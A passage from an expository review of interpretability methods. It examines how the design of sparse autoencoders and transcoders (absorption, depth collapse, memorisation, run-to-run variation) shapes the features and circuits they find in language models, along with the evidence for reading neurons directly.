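Unlimited queries also reduce the prior's influence on a linear surrogate's coefficients, but they make even tiny effects detectable. *Optimal Sparsity Testing in Linear regression Model* (2019) studies how to test whether a regression has at most a given number of non-zero coefficients. With enough queries, most networks would fail such a test for any small number, because nearly every input has some effect. The analyst therefore has to set a minimum effect size, such as a change of one percentage point in a loan applicant's score. Even then, a linear surrogate measures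 only average effects, so with or without a penalty it would miss x₂ in the earlier network 3x₁ + x₁x₂.

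## Do sparse autoencoders agree because of the language model or because of their design?

The surrogates so far describe a network in terms of inputs that people already understand, such as income and debt. With a language model, whose inputs are words, researchers mostly want to know what happens between input and output. At each layer, the model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites these activations in terms of features that people can often understand, such as "starts with S". Independently trained SAEs disagree about many individual features, but they always agree on what kind of thing a feature is, because their design determines it.

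### What every standard SAE builds in

An SAE works in two steps, which Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, write as

z = g(Wᵀx + b_e)

x̂ = Dz + b_d

The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list z, whose entries are called latents. The function g sets most of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each latent by its own fixed direction, a column of D, and adds the results to produce x̂, a copy of x. If only latents 12 and 907 are active, with values of 3 and 1.5, the copy is 3 times direction 12, plus 1.5 times direction 907, plus the constant b_d. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

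Σ ‖x − x̂‖² + λR(z)

where R is a charge for active latents, typically the sum of their values. The common types of SAE differ mainly in g. ReLU sets negative values to zero, JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest values, so it needs no charge.

All these types of SAE represent a concept as a single direction with a variable strength, combine concepts by addition, and use few of them at once. Training cannot change the first two properties. The number of active latents can vary, but the analyst largely controls it. A TopK SAE with k = 64 never uses more than 64 latents, so the claim that 64 concepts are enough for each activation only restates the analyst's setting. A high reconstruction error would suggest that the form is wrong. But an SAE may have tens of thousands of directions, enough to approximate many shapes that are not made of separate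 directions, so the error can be low even when the form is wrong.

### How a general feature acquires exceptions

The penalty on active latents can also distort features that do have the assumed form. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *A is for Absorption* with artificial activations made from four features whose directions were at right angles to each other. Feature 0 occurred in 25% of examples and the other three in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them perfectly.

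The researchers then let feature 1 occur only alongside feature 0, just as the word "short" always starts with S. They kept feature 1's overall rate at 5%. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 combined the directions of both features. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

An SAE can learn this exception because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Where both features are present, separate latents would each fire at strength 1, for a total of 2. A single combined latent fires at √2, about 1.41, because SAE directions normally have length 1 and the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1 has length √2. Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, so they differ in loss only through the penalty. Refitting on more data would not help, since the solution with the exception has the lower loss. Feature 0 has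 no exceptions in the data, but its latent has one in any SAE that reaches this solution.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. In one SAE, latent 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of cases it catches, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which fires on variants of that word, fired instead. Its direction was about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the S information. Switching off latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. That effect was no longer significant once the researchers had removed the S component from the latent's direction. The model was therefore using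 the fact that "short" starts with S, even though the latent that seemed to represent this fact did not fire.

Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, across three models and all three types of g. It was more common in SAEs with more latents and fewer active at once. The measured rates are probably too low, because the measure counts a case only if the general latent is completely inactive and a single other latent clearly dominates. The measure also stops working in the later layers of Gemma, where the model has already moved the first-letter information to another token.

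Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive a threshold for a related effect, in which one general direction ("fruit") replaces several specific ones ("apple", "banana", "pear"). They also call it absorption, although here the general direction takes over from the specific ones. Suppose k members of a family are active. Each consists of the shared direction, with length 1, plus its own perpendicular part, with length α. Let λ be the charge for each active latent. Using k specific latents costs λk and reconstructs perfectly. Using only the shared direction costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The shared direction is therefore cheaper when

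λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With three active members and α² = 0.3, the threshold is 0.45. An analyst who sets the sparsity penalty at 0.4 per active feature gets three specific features, but a penalty of 0.5 gives one general feature from the same activations.

In artificial data, the threshold predicted the change to within 6% in all 30 settings. That test compared the losses of the two solutions directly, so it mainly confirms the algebra. When Zhang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs, the change came within one step of the predicted setting in 12 of 16 cases. For the language model Pythia-160m, they preregistered a test that required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the result was +0.41. They traced this result to family size and developed a new measure, which compares how closely an SAE's directions match the general concept and the specific ones. On word families that they had not used to develop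 it, the new measure had correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 with the predicted threshold at two layers. Random groupings of words did not reproduce these results. The evidence from unseen families is good, but it covers one small model and a measure chosen after the original failed.

Changing the design does not remove the problem. Matryoshka SAEs contain nested sets of latents, and the smallest set must reconstruct the activations alone, which encourages general features. Earlier work found that this design reduces absorption in the 2024 sense. But Zhang and colleagues calculate that if the smallest set holds the general direction, the threshold for dropping the specific features falls to α². In the example above, that is 0.3 instead of 0.45, so at a penalty of 0.4 a standard SAE would produce features for three fruits and a Matryoshka SAE only one for "fruit". They also predict a lower threshold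 for Archetypal SAEs, whose directions must be averages of real activations. Both predictions need extra assumptions, but tests on artificial data supported the predictions.

### What each type of encoder misses

The choice of g also determines which concepts can have a latent to themselves. Hindupur and colleagues show that g usually replaces a list of scores with the nearest list of a permitted form. For the scores (3, 1, −2), the nearest list without negative numbers is (3, 1, 0), which is what ReLU returns. The nearest list that also has at most one non-zero entry is (3, 0, 0), which is what TopK returns when k = 1. JumpReLU combines ReLU with a step function. Each rule fits some arrangements of concepts and not others:

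| Type | When a latent fires | Which concepts it handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | The activation is on one side of a flat boundary | Those that no flat boundary separates from the rest |
| JumpReLU | The same | The same |
| TopK | Its score is among the k highest | Those that vary in more than k dimensions |

Hindupur and colleagues tested ReLU and JumpReLU on clusters of points at different distances from the origin, with each cluster standing for a concept. No straight line could separate the inner clusters from the others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1 for an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 for an inner one. TopK latents scored moderately on both.

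A second experiment used five clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, respectively. TopK SAEs used the same number of latents for each cluster and explained at least 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. With k = 8, for example, they did so only for the 6-dimensional cluster. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for the more complex clusters and explained at least 80% of the variance in nearly all cases.

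Hindupur and colleagues designed these clusters to violate the assumptions, so the results prove only that the failures are possible. Their other two experiments used activations from trained networks. In small language models trained on an artificial grammar, the ReLU and JumpReLU latents matched parts of speech imperfectly. The researchers also tested SpaDE, an SAE they designed whose latents fire according to distance from a reference point, and its latents matched parts of speech perfectly. SpaDE also scored best on ten image classes in the vision network DINOv2. But parts of speech and image classes are human categories, so a high score does not prove that the network computes with them. SpaDE also has its own assumption, that distance separates concepts, and Hindupur and colleagues do not present it as the best choice in general.

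A hundred ReLU SAEs trained on the first set of clusters would all lack a clean latent for the inner cluster. An analyst could easily conclude from this that the network does not represent the concept.

### Concepts that persist and concepts that curve

SAEs process each token separately, although the meaning of a text builds up over many tokens. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, make the consequence explicit with Bayes' rule. Minimising the SAE's loss is equivalent to finding the most probable latents, given the activations and a prior belief about the latents. The charge for active latents plays the role of the prior, and because the loss adds up a separate charge for each token, the prior is a product:

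P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

A product of identical terms means that the latents at one token carry no information about those at the next, and the expected number of active latents is the same at the first token as at the 500th.

Neither assumption holds for real activations. In two language models, Lubana and colleagues found that activations varied in more dimensions later in a text, and that the previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in an activation. The assumptions are a prior and not a strict constraint, so an SAE can still give similar latents to successive activations that are similar, although the loss doesn't reward it for doing so.

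Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts:

x_t = Dz_p,t + Dz_n,t

The predictable part, z_p, comes from earlier activations, which the method combines with an attention mechanism like those in language models. The novel part, z_n, is what an ordinary SAE finds in the remainder, and only this part has to be sparse. The researchers trained this model and three types of SAE on Gemma 2 2B. On web text, the new model and the best SAE had the same reconstruction error, 0.139. They then measured how similar each description was to the slowly and quickly changing parts of the activations, on a scale from 0 to 1:

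| Description | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Temporal, predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Temporal, novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The three SAEs agree almost exactly, so an analyst who compared only them might conclude that the language model mostly tracks the latest word. An equally faithful model with a different prior finds much more structure that changes slowly across the text. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, grouping words by their SAE latents suggested the misleading reading "the old man", while the other model's predictable part linked the words correctly.

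The new model's results also depend partly on its design. A part built from earlier activations will tend to change slowly for any text. That part's match with event boundaries in 50 short stories is better evidence about the language model, because the design doesn't fix where those boundaries fall. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that they still assume the novel part is independent from one token to the next.

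Some concepts also have a shape that a single direction cannot express. Suppose a language model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. An SAE can give each day its own direction and reconstruct all seven perfectly with one active latent per day, just as it could if the days were seven unrelated, perpendicular directions. Two coordinates would be enough to describe the circle, but most days would need both, so the penalty on active latents favours seven separate features. Only the angles between the features' directions then reflect the circle. Neighbouring days have a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) of 0.62 on the circle, compared with 0 for unrelated directions.

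Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, represents days, years, temperatures and colours along curves or surfaces, known as manifolds. When they moved an activation along the path from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the manifold's shape.

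Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each curve or surface, they added latents one at a time and measured how much of the shape the group could reconstruct. An ideal SAE would need only as many latents as the shape has dimensions, and the same latents would fire everywhere on it. On average, the real SAEs needed many more. They broke the shapes into overlapping pieces, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. When the shape represented calendar years, for example, most SAEs had some latents that fired for years with a particular final digit and others that fired for a particular decade.

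All five types therefore break up shapes that are continuous in the language model. Someone who reads their latents one at a time would mistake the pieces for separate concepts.

### What changes between training runs

SAEs agree much less about individual features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

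By this standard, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their 32,768 latents. Two larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Many unmatched latents were still easy to interpret, so a single training run misses interpretable features that another run would find. Overlap increased with training time and decreased with the number of latents.

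The consensus rule removes most individual features here, as intended. The features that survive have passed a real test, because the design doesn't require two runs to find the same one. But all nine SAEs describe activations as sparse sums of directions, so the rule cannot detect an error in that description.

SAEs that agree on a feature can also distort it in the same way. An exception caused by absorption lowers the loss whatever the starting weights, so it can appear in SAEs trained from different seeds. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs trained with a penalty on the latents' values than between TopK SAEs, yet ReLU SAEs were among those that missed the inner clusters in the earlier experiment. Some agreement may also come from the text rather than from what the language model has learned. Researchers can test this by training SAEs on language models with random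 weights.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. Bhalla and colleagues interpret the instability more favourably. A curve can be cut into pieces in many ways, so two SAEs can have different latents and still describe the same curve correctly. If so, the analyst should compare groups of latents instead of single ones.

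### Dropping the learned dictionary

One way to find out how much the SAE contributes is to study the language model without one. Each neuron in a language model's MLP layers adds its own fixed direction, scaled by its activation, to the model's running representation of the token. The neurons therefore already form a dictionary of directions, learned in the language model's own training. Researchers had mostly given up on interpreting this dictionary because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

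In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata's explanation of the cat-and-car neuron is that it detects a V shape common to both. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected to him.

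In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap examine both what makes neurons fire and what neurons add to the model's representation. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. The number of meanings a researcher finds in a neuron can therefore depend on whether they examine its inputs or its output.

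There is also evidence that few neurons matter at once. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAE latents. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons for each token in the pruned parts of a Qwen model raised its prediction loss by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed to stay within the same limit on loss. The share needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as Gemma 3 models grew, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

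These results don't support the three assumptions behind SAEs equally. An MLP's architecture adds its neurons' outputs together, so SAEs can't be wrong to assume addition there. The results give some independent support to sparsity, because nobody trained a dictionary to be sparse here, and the loss could have risen sharply when the researchers removed most of the neurons but didn't. They give much less support to the assumption that each concept has one direction, because every neuron also has one output direction. If the model represents weekdays as a circle spread over many neurons, someone who reads the neurons one at a time will miss it, just as they would with SAE latents.

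Readable neurons weaken the original reason for training SAEs, which was that neurons were unreadable. They don't prove that SAE features are wrong, since two readable descriptions of the same activations can both be accurate. They can also help check particular features. If a "starts with S" neuron fired on "short" but the matching SAE latent did not, that would suggest that the latent's exception came from the training penalty on active latents.

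Researchers still disagree about how well people can interpret neurons. According to the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that more than 99.99% of what happens inside the leading models is still not understood. In practical tests, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour.

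### The case for SAEs

Defenders of SAEs can accept that the form is an assumption and point out that it does not determine the content. Nothing in the equations requires a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge or for Hebrew script, yet researchers have found both. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reports that features are largely universal between different models, and that activating one changes a model's behaviour in predictable ways, which an arbitrary direction would be unlikely to do.

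Bhalla and colleagues add that an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry, even if no single latent shows it. When they grouped latents by which ones tend to fire together or exclude each other, they recovered known shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. On this view, many of the failures come from interpreting latents one at a time, and better analysis of the same SAEs can fix them. Bhalla and colleagues still call their grouping method a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

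This strongly supports using SAEs to find directions that matter to a language model, but gives less support to the claim that each latent is one of the model's own concepts. In Pythia-160m, Zhang and colleagues added the direction for a general category, such as "fruit", to the model's activations. The model's preference for the category's name rose by 0.0523, fell by 0.0474 when they reversed the direction, and hardly changed when they used a random one. Adding the direction for the category's specific members also raised the preference by 0.0523. The experiment therefore shows that the model responds to this family of directions, but not which of them, if any, is its concept of fruit.

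## Can the design of a transcoder decide what circuit is found?

An SAE describes what a language model represents at one point in its processing, but not how the model computes it. To study the computation, researchers train transcoders to imitate the model's layers, then use them to identify a circuit. The transcoder's design can determine which circuit the researchers find. In a small hand-built network, one common design revealed both steps of the computation and another revealed only one, although both reproduced the network perfectly.

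### From transcoder to circuit

A language model's attention layers move information between tokens, and its MLP layers process each token separately. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) approximates an MLP layer with a wider one in which only a few units, called features, are active at once. Each feature responds to one direction in the layer's input and adds a fixed direction to the predicted output. This is called a per-layer transcoder because each MLP layer has its own.

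Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, explains why training a transcoder is riskier than training an SAE. A transcoder's features imply an account of how the layer works, but a transcoder can predict the right output using the wrong mechanism. Olah calls a transcoder mechanistically faithful if it uses the same mechanism as the network.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to their own MLP layer and all later ones. Its prediction for layer ℓ is

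ŷ_ℓ = W₁→ℓ a₁ + W₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Wℓ→ℓ aℓ

where a₁ lists the activations of the features at layer 1, and W₁→ℓ holds the directions that those features write at layer ℓ. A per-layer transcoder has only the last term.

To find the circuit for one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues follow four steps:

1. Record the language model's attention patterns and hold them fixed.
2. Replace each MLP layer with the transcoder's prediction, plus a correction for its error.
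3. Calculate each active feature's direct effect on later features, which is its activation multiplied by the weight between them.
4. Remove the features and links that hardly affect the output.

After the second step, the replacement matches the language model exactly on that prompt, however good or bad the transcoder is, so the match is no evidence that the circuit is right.

Cross-layer transcoders give shorter circuits than per-layer transcoders. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer circuit had a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features at layer 1. This makes the circuit much easier to read, but it may hide real steps. In the per-layer circuit, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues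 acknowledge that the cross-layer circuit cannot show this mutual reinforcement, and that it is unfaithful to the extent that the reinforcement also happens in the language model.

### A two-step network that looks like one step

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested the two designs on a network whose circuit they knew, because they had set its weights by hand. It has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The answer is yes if a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

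e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

y = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1 and b = −1, then e = 1. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. So e + f equals 1 exactly when a and b differ. Likewise, g + h equals 1 exactly when c and d differ, and y equals 1 only when both pairs differ.

Lange and colleagues trained both types of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the network perfectly. The per-layer transcoder's second-layer features read only e, f, g and h, and became active only when the answer was yes. The design did not force this result, because the features could have read the original inputs, which were still present in the running representation.

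With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer version never activated a second-layer feature. Eight first-layer features performed the whole computation. Four of them each responded to one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected matching pairs and set the corresponding intermediate values to zero. The cross-layer transcoder had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table, which Lange and colleagues call depth collapse.

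When a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, both e and g equal 1, so y = 1. If a researcher sets e to 0, the network's answer falls to 0. The cross-layer circuit has no link from e to y, so it wrongly implies that the answer will stay at 1.

### Why the shortcut costs less

A per-layer transcoder is a special case of a cross-layer one, as *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) points out. The cross-layer family therefore contains the correct two-step circuit, and the bias comes from the training loss. Ameisen and colleagues' loss charges each active feature

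λ · tanh(c · ‖W‖ · a)

where a is the feature's activation, λ and c are constants, and ‖W‖ is the length of all its output directions joined into a single vector. Joining N directions of length 1 gives a vector of length √N, so writing to four layers only doubles the length. The tanh function also levels off at 1, which makes extra outputs cheaper still. With λ = 1, c·a = 1 and output directions of length 1, the penalties are:

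| Arrangement | Penalty |
|---|---|
| One feature that writes to one layer | 0.76 |
| One feature that writes to two layers | 0.89 |
| Two features that each write to one layer | 1.52 |

Writing to a second layer raises the penalty by 0.13, while activating a second feature raises it by 0.76. TopK transcoders limit only the number of active features, so they don't penalize extra outputs.

Shallow circuits can keep this advantage even though they usually need many more features, because the penalty applies only to active features. A lookup table with thousands of entries incurs little penalty if only one or two are active at a time. But Lange and colleagues point out that lookup tables may become infeasible with many more inputs than their network's four, which would force the transcoder to keep the intermediate steps.

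### Signs of the same bias in language models

Lange and colleagues also looked for depth collapse in real language models. They trained both types of transcoder on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, with the same 100 million tokens of text, 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active features per layer. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. Since the set-ups otherwise matched, the design probably caused the imbalance. But a cross-layer transcoder should have fewer late features anyway, because it is designed to merge repeated ones, so we can't tell from the imbalance how many real steps are missing.

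They then traced circuits in Gemma 2 2B for several dozen prompts, including memorised texts, prompts they had written and random sentences from the internet. For each circuit, they calculated how much of the total positive contribution came from features up to each layer. With per-layer transcoders, this share rose steadily with each layer. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers. This comparison is weaker than the one on GPT-2 because different groups trained the two kinds of transcoder.

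In one example, Gemma correctly predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT licence, a short standard text that accompanies much open-source software. In the per-layer circuit, two groups of late features produce this prediction. One promotes any form of "sell", such as "sold" or "sale". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. Lange and colleagues interpret this as general grammar plus a small memorised correction.

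In the cross-layer circuit, the features that promote "sell" connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which respond to particular tokens or are always active. These connections look like pure memorisation. The researchers searched the circuit for a counterpart to the present-tense features and found none.

The researchers tested the present-tense features on new text. The features activated at the expected positions in 11 of 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and in none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers pushed the features in the opposite direction, Gemma predicted "selling" instead of "sell", and similar changes occurred in a licence they had made up. The features therefore respond to something more general than the MIT licence. The intervention is weaker evidence that Gemma uses them as a separate step, because subtracting a direction that favours present-tense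 verbs should make such verbs less likely whether or not it does.

Lange and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know Gemma's true circuit. Gemma may use a shallow lookup table here, in which case the cross-layer circuit is right and the per-layer transcoders have added a step that Gemma doesn't perform.

### Does a missing step matter?

In an online discussion of these results, one reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested trying values other than +1 and −1 in the toy network. Lange agreed that this would be interesting but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement than correct prediction. For example, two models might always give the same answers but use different circuits because one multiplies by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school.

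A second reader asked whether the missing step matters, since a single layer can compute the whole function. Lange replied that a transcoder is meant to show how the original network solved the task, and that the original used two steps.

A one-layer version of the toy network supports Lange's distinction. It needs four features such as ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), one for each input with the answer yes. Its outputs match the two-step network's for all inputs between −1 and 1, so testing within that range would not distinguish them. The outputs differ for some inputs outside the range. For example, at a = 2, b = −1, c = d = 0, the two-step network outputs 1 and the one-layer version outputs 0. The one-layer version is good enough for predicting the network's answers to ordinary inputs, but it is misleading about what would happen if someone changed e.

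The second reader also suggested that the cross-layer transcoder might have missed one feature in the MIT licence case. Lange answered that the loss encourages such omissions and that more case studies were under way. One case cannot distinguish a general bias from a chance omission, so the matched comparison on GPT-2 is better evidence for the bias. Lange also mentioned that cross-layer transcoders fail, for unexplained reasons, on memorised sequences, even though these should be the simplest cases. The MIT licence may therefore be an unusually bad case for this design.

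### How a transcoder can invent a memory

Per-layer transcoders can also be unfaithful, as Olah's toy model demonstrates. The target is a single layer that outputs the absolute value of each input, which two neurons per input can compute exactly:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, it learned almost exactly these features. Olah then made one input p, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere, appear in 5% of the training examples. The transcoder learned an extra feature that responded to p as a whole and wrote all three outputs at once, and the ordinary features for those three inputs stopped activating on p. The target layer treats p like any other input, so the transcoder had memorised p even though the target had not.

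The extra feature reduces the number of features that p activates from three to one, so the sparsity penalty favours memorisation. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that memorisation depended on their product. If either is zero, training does not favour this kind of feature.

If the transcoders' training text contained many copies of the MIT licence, both designs met both of Olah's conditions. The per-layer circuit also included direct links from the licence's words to the features that promote "sell". Lange and colleagues thought these links might represent memorisation. Memorisation by the transcoders may therefore be the only reason that the circuits from both designs suggest Gemma memorised part of the licence.

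### Matching the layer's responses

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Suppose the memorised feature is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and is the only active one near p. Lowering x₁ from 1 to 0.9 should lower only the first output, but this feature lowers all three to 0.9. The transcoder's Jacobian is therefore wrong at p even though its output is correct.

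Jacobian matching adds a penalty for the squared difference between the two tables. Calculating the full tables would take a lot of computation, so Olah multiplies both by random vectors and compares the results, which gives an equivalent penalty on average. In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature, although the features for the first three inputs remained slightly distorted.

Olah describes the work as very preliminary and notes two difficulties. A transcoder might match the Jacobian through barely active features with large weights, without using the right mechanism. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a language model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian will contain small effects from those other features, and a good transcoder should leave those effects out.

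In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the Jacobian to compare designs on an 18-layer language model. Transcoders appeared to match the real layer's Jacobian less well as they grew. Because of its form, a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to small changes in its input along at most 50 independent directions, so all such transcoders share that limit even if the real layer responds along many more. The paper's alternative replaces each feature's fixed output direction with a matrix, so a single active unit can respond along many directions. It matched the Jacobian substantially better with the same number of active units, but its circuits are somewhat more unwieldy.

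The fixed output direction can also shape the circuit. Lindsey and colleagues report that transcoders split addition into separate facts, such as "a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 ends in 5". Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so that a simple transformation can do the arithmetic. The list of facts is accurate in a sense, but it leaves out this structure.

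Lange and colleagues thought the most promising remedy for depth collapse was to change the penalty so that it adds up the lengths of a feature's output directions, instead of joining them into one vector and taking its length. The penalty for writing to N layers would then be about N instead of √N. Hansen tried this on cross-layer transcoders for the language model Qwen 3 and saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers. The tanh function may be part of the reason. If it still applies to the total, writing to a second layer in the earlier example raises the penalty by only 0.20, from 0.76 to 0.96, while adding a second feature raises it by 0.76. Applying tanh to each layer's output separately would remove this difference.

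### What training again can reveal

Lange and colleagues showed that the training loss can favour a circuit with a missing step. Many cross-layer transcoders could plausibly agree on the same wrong circuit, since the same loss would favour it whatever the starting weights, but this is an inference. Several groups have rebuilt the method of Ameisen and colleagues, some with per-layer transcoders and some with cross-layer ones. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, reports that they reproduced many of the original findings. Groups that used the same design and penalty would also have reproduced any bias these introduced.

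The best evidence on repeated training comes from per-layer transcoders. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, where the two in each pair differed only in their random starting weights. They identified shared features much as Paulo and Belrose did for SAEs, and checked whether each shared feature also matched a single neuron in the language model.

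| Features per transcoder | Shared between runs | Shared and matching a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Most features differed between runs, and at most sizes the majority of the shared features matched neurons. These neuron-like features also accounted for almost all of the transcoder's match with the layer's Jacobian. That match was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect, and the other features alone scored about 0.05. Agreement between runs therefore helped to identify features that correspond to something in the language model.

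Starting weights can also create agreement. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized each feature's input direction to that of a neuron, 92% of the features still resembled a neuron after training, compared with 11% after a random start, though both methods reached the same loss. An analyst who always used the neuron-based start would consistently find neuron-like features and could mistake this pattern for a property of the language model.

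Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined two public cross-layer transcoders. The less a feature resembled any neuron in its own layer, the more of its output went to later layers, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They consider this preliminary evidence that the cross-layer links are unfaithful. However, a feature that a language model actually computes over several layers might also not resemble any single neuron.

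Circuits can vary between training runs even more than features do. Li (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* that circuits built from SAEs lose much of their content when transferred between runs, because features just below the cutoff for activity in one run are often above it in another. If cross-layer transcoders behave similarly, their circuits could differ in many details yet all omit the same intermediate step. Researchers could test this on the XOR network by training many cross-layer transcoders from different starting weights, using both the original and modified penalties, and counting how often the circuits omit the second step.

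## Can fidelity scores or direct tests on the network settle the matter?

A surrogate's fidelity score, which measures how closely its outputs match the network's, limits how wrong the surrogate can be about some properties of the network. For other properties, no score is high enough to rule out a large mistake, and the analyst has to test the network itself.

### What a high score guarantees

Let d be the root mean squared difference between the outputs of the network f and the surrogate g. Suppose P is a property that can be expressed as a number, and that it never differs between two functions by more than L times the distance between them. Then

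|P(f) − P(g)| ≤ L·d

so the surrogate misstates the property by at most L·d.

Average effects behave this way. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, the average effect of raising x₂ from −1 to +1 is twice the average of x₂·f. Replacing f with g changes the average of x₂·f by at most d, so the average effect changes by at most 2d, and L is 2. The average effect computed from a surrogate with d = 0.1 is therefore off by at most 0.2.

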